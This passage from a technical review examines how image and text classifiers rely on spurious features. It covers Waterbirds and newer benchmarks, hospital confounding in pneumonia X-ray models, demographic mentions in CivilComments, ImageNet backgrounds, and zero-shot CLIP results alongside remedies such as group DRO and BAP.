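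The gap is larger on the datasets with more groups. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it is hard to find settings that suit many weak groups at once, and that group DRO can overfit one minority group at the expense of the others. They acknowledge that the datasets differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison. Sampling noise also accounts for part of the increase. SpuCoSun has 12 minority groups with about 250 test images each. Even if a model had a true accuracy of 70% on all of them, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 5 points lower.

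All eight remedies beat ERM on all five datasets, so Waterbirds correctly predicts that they help. It is much worse at predicting which one helps most. SPARE came first on Waterbirds but seventh out of eight on both SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun.

Tuning can matter more than any of these differences. Across the datasets, the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy that the best settings gave. On UrbanCars, careful tuning improved on earlier published results for the same methods by 23% on average. Tuning also takes about 100 times more computation for methods that guess the groups, because every combination of settings requires a new guess and a new training run. Joshi and colleagues propose checking the guessed groups directly against a labelled validation set, since more accurate guesses generally led to better final models.

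### Benchmarks since 2025

Tests of new methods still rely heavily on the old datasets. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues used Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, which each have two classes and four groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses five benchmarks, but only one of them, a five-class version of Colored MNIST, tests a spurious correlation with more than two classes.

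*Spawrious* (2023) includes "many-to-many" correlations, in which several classes share several backgrounds, and notes that existing benchmarks did not explicitly test these. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for covering a narrow task with groups known in advance. It tests vision-language models on a wider range of spurious correlations, and the best model scored 37.9%.

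Delzer and Bender changed the amount of data instead. They argue that tests with many minority examples in the validation set, as in Waterbirds, make remedies look more practical than they are. On their small datasets, methods based on explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which alters each image just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed, and if it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training set under its original label. The teacher can be a human expert or, for large experiments, a model without the bias, so the method uses information that the others lack.

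### What Waterbirds can be expected to predict

One defence of Waterbirds is that it is a controlled test of a single mechanism, a network's reliance on the background despite counterexamples, so there is no reason to expect it to predict rankings on data that are difficult for other reasons. Bell and colleagues similarly say that they are criticising the use of MultiNLI for a purpose its creators did not intend.

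This defence works well against the comparison with NICO++. Yang and colleagues list attribute imbalance, class imbalance and missing groups among its difficulties, but not spurious correlation. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) describes it as a benchmark for generalising to new domains, and it had to be converted before it could be used there to study spurious correlations. Bell and colleagues' own measure, K, is −0.47 for NICO++, which is consistent with this.

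The defence does not justify using Waterbirds alone to choose between remedies. In SpuCoAnimals, the background is also the spurious feature and half of the classes are the same as in Waterbirds, yet the best method on Waterbirds was one of the worst on SpuCoAnimals. A lead of a few points on Waterbirds is therefore little reason to prefer a remedy, even for other photographs with misleading backgrounds.

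## Evidence from natural datasets and large pretrained models

Sagawa and colleagues built the correlation into Waterbirds. To show that the same failure occurs in natural data, researchers need evidence that a model relies on a spurious feature and that its training data contained counterexamples. Evidence of counterexamples is often harder to get, because hospitals and websites rarely record which examples break a correlation.

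### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but 1.2% of those from the NIH, so the hospital alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia.

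The hospital and diagnosis are recorded for every X-ray, so we know there were many counterexamples. The data included 1,353 NIH X-rays with pneumonia and 27,881 Mount Sinai X-rays without it, and about 70% of the patients were in the training set. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so some are probably wrong.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that ranking is no better than guessing, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Networks trained on only one hospital's X-rays did about as well at that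 hospital (0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH).

The jointly trained network's AUC fell to 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, Indiana University's patient network. This was no worse than the AUCs of the two single-hospital networks there (0.756 and 0.725). The main problem was that testing on the hospitals used for training made the network look much better than it was.

To isolate the effect of the correlation, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, and only its distribution between the hospitals varied:

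| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The stronger the correlation, the better the network did on the familiar hospitals and the worse it seemed to do in Indiana. Every set contained counterexamples, although the most skewed ones had only about 10 pneumonia patients from the hospital where the disease was rare. The improvement at the familiar hospitals is clear, but the decline in Indiana is less certain because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

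The pneumonia example differs somewhat from Waterbirds because an X-ray alone is not enough to diagnose pneumonia. Doctors also need the patient's symptoms and history. When the image is ambiguous, knowing which hospital took it helps predict the diagnosis, just as colour helps predict the label in Colored MNIST.

Kirichenko and colleagues, among others, say that the pneumonia network relied on metal tokens, which technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But the heatmaps that highlight these tokens come from a different network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. This network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and it did not need the tokens to do so. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital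 with at least 95% confidence, so covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital from the pneumonia network.

### Comments that mention a demographic group

In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether it mentions a demographic group. The annotations cover eight groups, including women, Muslims and Black people, so it is possible to count the counterexamples among the 269,038 training comments:

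| Training comments | Non-toxic | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a group | 90,337 | 17,784 | 16.4% |
| Mention none | 148,186 | 12,731 | 7.9% |

Comments that mention a group are about twice as likely to be toxic as those that don't. But 103,068 comments, or 38% of the training set, go against this correlation, compared with 5% of the images in Waterbirds. Most comments that mention a group are not toxic, so a classifier that flagged all of them would be wrong about most of them.

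*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, contains the standard version of CivilComments. It reports that DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, had an average accuracy of 92.2% when fine-tuned on the comments with ERM, but 56.0% on the worst of the 16 groups, each a combination of a demographic group and a label. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

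Low worst-group accuracy could partly reflect class imbalance, so these figures do not show how much of the problem comes from the mentions. A classifier that called every comment non-toxic would be right for 88.7% of the training comments but would miss every toxic one.

Accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention a group is a more direct test, because a bias towards the more common class, non-toxic, would raise it. In one run in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a model correctly classified 60.1% of the non-toxic comments that mentioned Muslims but only 44.0% of those that mentioned Black people, so it flagged more than half of the latter as toxic. The comments about the two groups may also differ in tone or topic, so a cleaner test would change only the name of the group in otherwise identical comments.

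To measure how much the counterexamples help, Kirichenko and colleagues removed them all, leaving only toxic comments that mention a group and non-toxic comments that do not. Worst-group accuracy with ERM fell from 55.6% to 8.4%, and average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 73.8%. The counterexamples therefore help a lot, as they do on Waterbirds.

However, people often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, so part of the reliance may be what ERM should learn from these data, as with the X-rays.

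CivilComments was also the only one of the ten *WILDS* datasets on which group DRO beat ERM. Most of the others test models on places or sources absent from the training data. For example, the accuracy of a tumour detector trained with ERM fell from 93.2% at the hospitals in its training set to 70.3% at a new one, where group DRO scored 68.4%. Such failures are at least as serious in practice, but they don't show that a model ignored counterexamples.

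### Backgrounds in ImageNet

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks trained on ordinary photographs also rely on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.3% when the background came from another photograph of the same class, and to 76.3% when it came from a random class.

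The last two figures both come from composite images, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the background. Misleading backgrounds lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 6 percentage points, and the drop ranged from 6 to 14 points across the five ImageNet networks tested. Cutting and pasting lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by another 14 points, more than twice as much as the misleading backgrounds did. This is another reason to be careful when interpreting errors on composite images such as those in Waterbirds.

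Networks trained only on the nine classes lost more, 13 to 22 points. Xiao and colleagues suspected that ImageNet networks do better because they see more images or learn finer classes, but a preliminary test supported neither explanation. More accurate networks generally relied less on the background.

Nobody has labelled ImageNet's backgrounds as typical or misleading, so the presence of counterexamples has to be inferred. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore help predict the class but apparently do not determine it in many photographs, which suggests that the training set contains many counterexamples. This evidence is indirect, because a better network might predict the class more accurately from the same backgrounds.

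Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether refitting the last layer helps here too. They kept the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fixed and fitted a new final layer for the nine classes, either on the original photographs or on composites with random backgrounds:

| Data for the final layer | Predicts the background's class instead of the object's | Keeps its prediction when the background changes |
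|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 14.8% | 87.5% |
| Random backgrounds | 11.2% | 92.4% |
| Both | 11.7% | 93.1% |

Refitting removed about a quarter of the predictions that followed the background, a much smaller improvement than on Waterbirds, where the same procedure removed about 70% of the errors on the worst group. Accuracy on the original photographs fell slightly, because the background helps to classify them.

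A test on texture shows more clearly that the final layer is not always the main problem. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify an object by its texture instead of its shape. When the two conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting its final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

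### Classifying Waterbirds from text prompts

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify the Waterbirds images without training on them. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Its training on pictures and their captions gives each picture a vector close to that of its own caption. To classify a bird, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and chooses the class y with the highest similarity:

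prediction = the y that maximises cos( image vector, vector of caption y )

This method, called zero-shot classification, does not use the Waterbirds training images, so their correlation and counterexamples cannot affect the result. Any reliance on the background must come from pretraining or the choice of captions.

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, and Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report these results on Waterbirds:

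| Model | Scores from | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 41.4% | 68.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9% | 83.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Zaazou and Thomas | 51.3% | 74.5% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | Zaazou and Thomas | 50.9% | 72.4% |

All five have lower worst-group accuracy than most ERM networks trained on Waterbirds. Larger models do not always do better, since ViT-L/14 is much larger than ViT-B/32 but has lower worst-group accuracy.

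The background is at least partly responsible. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured how far the image vectors of each group lie from the caption "a photo of a waterbird", allowing for the spread within the group. On average, landbirds on water were closer to this caption than waterbirds on land were.

The class names are probably another cause. "Landbird" is a rare word, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that more specific descriptions of the birds consistently improved worst-group accuracy with a version of their method. For the same three CLIP models, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 5 to 12 points on CelebA, where the classes are easier to describe, and 27 to 52 points on Waterbirds.

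Some methods correct the image vectors without retraining the model. TIE, which Lu, Chai and Wang introduced in 2025, shifts each vector along a direction derived from captions that describe the background. In the comparison by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, it raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 31.9% to 78.8% when given the background of each test image, and to 61.6% when the background had to be predicted.

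Their own method, density-aware translation, lowers an image's similarity to a group's caption if the image is unlike reference images from that group. It reached 83.3%, or 79.8% when the model guessed the backgrounds of the reference images. The method requires no training and leaves CLIP unchanged, but it still depends on the counterexamples, because it uses 56 reference images per group from the Waterbirds training set, which has only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

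Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words, can also rely on an object's surroundings. *SpurLens* (2025) compares how often such models recognise an object in images with and without a related cue. For American alligators, the largest gap was 24.7 points for Llama 3.2, with lily pads as the cue, and 17.3 points for GPT-4o mini, with water. These figures are probably too high, because each is the largest gap among 32 candidate cues, and each comparison uses only 50 images with the cue and 50 without. The comparisons also do not test whether the models had seen counterexamples in training.

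### Birds on random backgrounds before the skewed data

Zaazou and Thomas also trained a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features, using ERM with extra weight for the smaller class. With the standard 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 61.6%, ten points above zero-shot classification, which involves no training on Waterbirds. With a 100% correlation, it was 24.5%, less than half the zero-shot figure.

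They then changed the features before training on Waterbirds, with a method called background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP):

1. Cut a bird out of its photograph, paste it onto 10 random backgrounds and average the resulting CLIP vectors. In the average, the influence of any single background is small. This "anchor" stands for the bird.
2. Paste the same bird onto more random backgrounds and train the image network to give each composite a vector close to the anchor.
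3. Freeze the network and train a linear classifier on the skewed Waterbirds data with ERM.

Better features might simply come from seeing the birds on many backgrounds. As a control, Zaazou and Thomas trained another network on the same kind of composites with the same amount of computing. It learned to predict the bird's class with cross-entropy instead of matching anchors. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

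| Features | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Data-matched control | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

With BAP, worst-group accuracy stays above 90% even when the Waterbirds training set contains no counterexamples. But the control accounts for most of the improvement. For CLIP at 100% correlation, the control gains 47 points over the original features, and BAP adds another 20.

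The composites in the first two steps provide counterexamples, so the result does not show that a model can learn to ignore the background without them. Zaazou and Thomas excluded every bird in the validation and test sets, leaving exactly the 4,795 birds in the Waterbirds training set. The network was therefore trained on these birds against many backgrounds before it was trained on them against the matching ones. Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping works similarly.

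BAP's advantage over the control also depends on the version of CLIP. Across four versions trained on different collections of images and captions, the control's worst-group accuracy at 100% correlation ranged from 63.6% to 87.4%, while BAP's stayed between 91.1% and 92.2%. With OpenAI's original version, BAP was less than four percentage points ahead.

BAP's benefit extends beyond pasted images to natural photographs of birds in typical and unusual surroundings, where it raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original features. In another test, where all the cars in the training set were on grass and all the trucks on water, worst-group accuracy rose by 30 points, although the composites for that test had included no trucks. The method still requires someone to know that the background is the problem, and it makes the network worse at recognising scenes.

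### When several causes could explain one gap

Unlike the background in Waterbirds, "hospital" in the X-ray data stands for many differences. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH's, and most of its X-rays came from portable machines used for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. Its labels were also broader, because the labelling software counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The network could have picked up any of these differences, some of which, such as age, may be medically relevant.

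Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. Zech and colleagues trained another network that identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

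A gap in accuracy between groups may also arise without a spurious correlation. *WILDS* describes a test on records of police stops in New York, in which models had to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly by race and location, but training separate models for the groups with the worst results did not help. Predictions were worst for Black and Hispanic people, who made up more than 90% of the stops and so were not a minority in the data. *WILDS* suggests that the data for some groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

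For large pretrained models, the contents of the training data are another unknown. CLIP's training data may include thousands of images of gulls in car parks or hardly any. Counting them would require searching an enormous collection, which OpenAI has not released for the original version. The control's scores vary widely across the four versions of CLIP, which suggests that the choice of collection matters a great deal but does not show which images make the difference.
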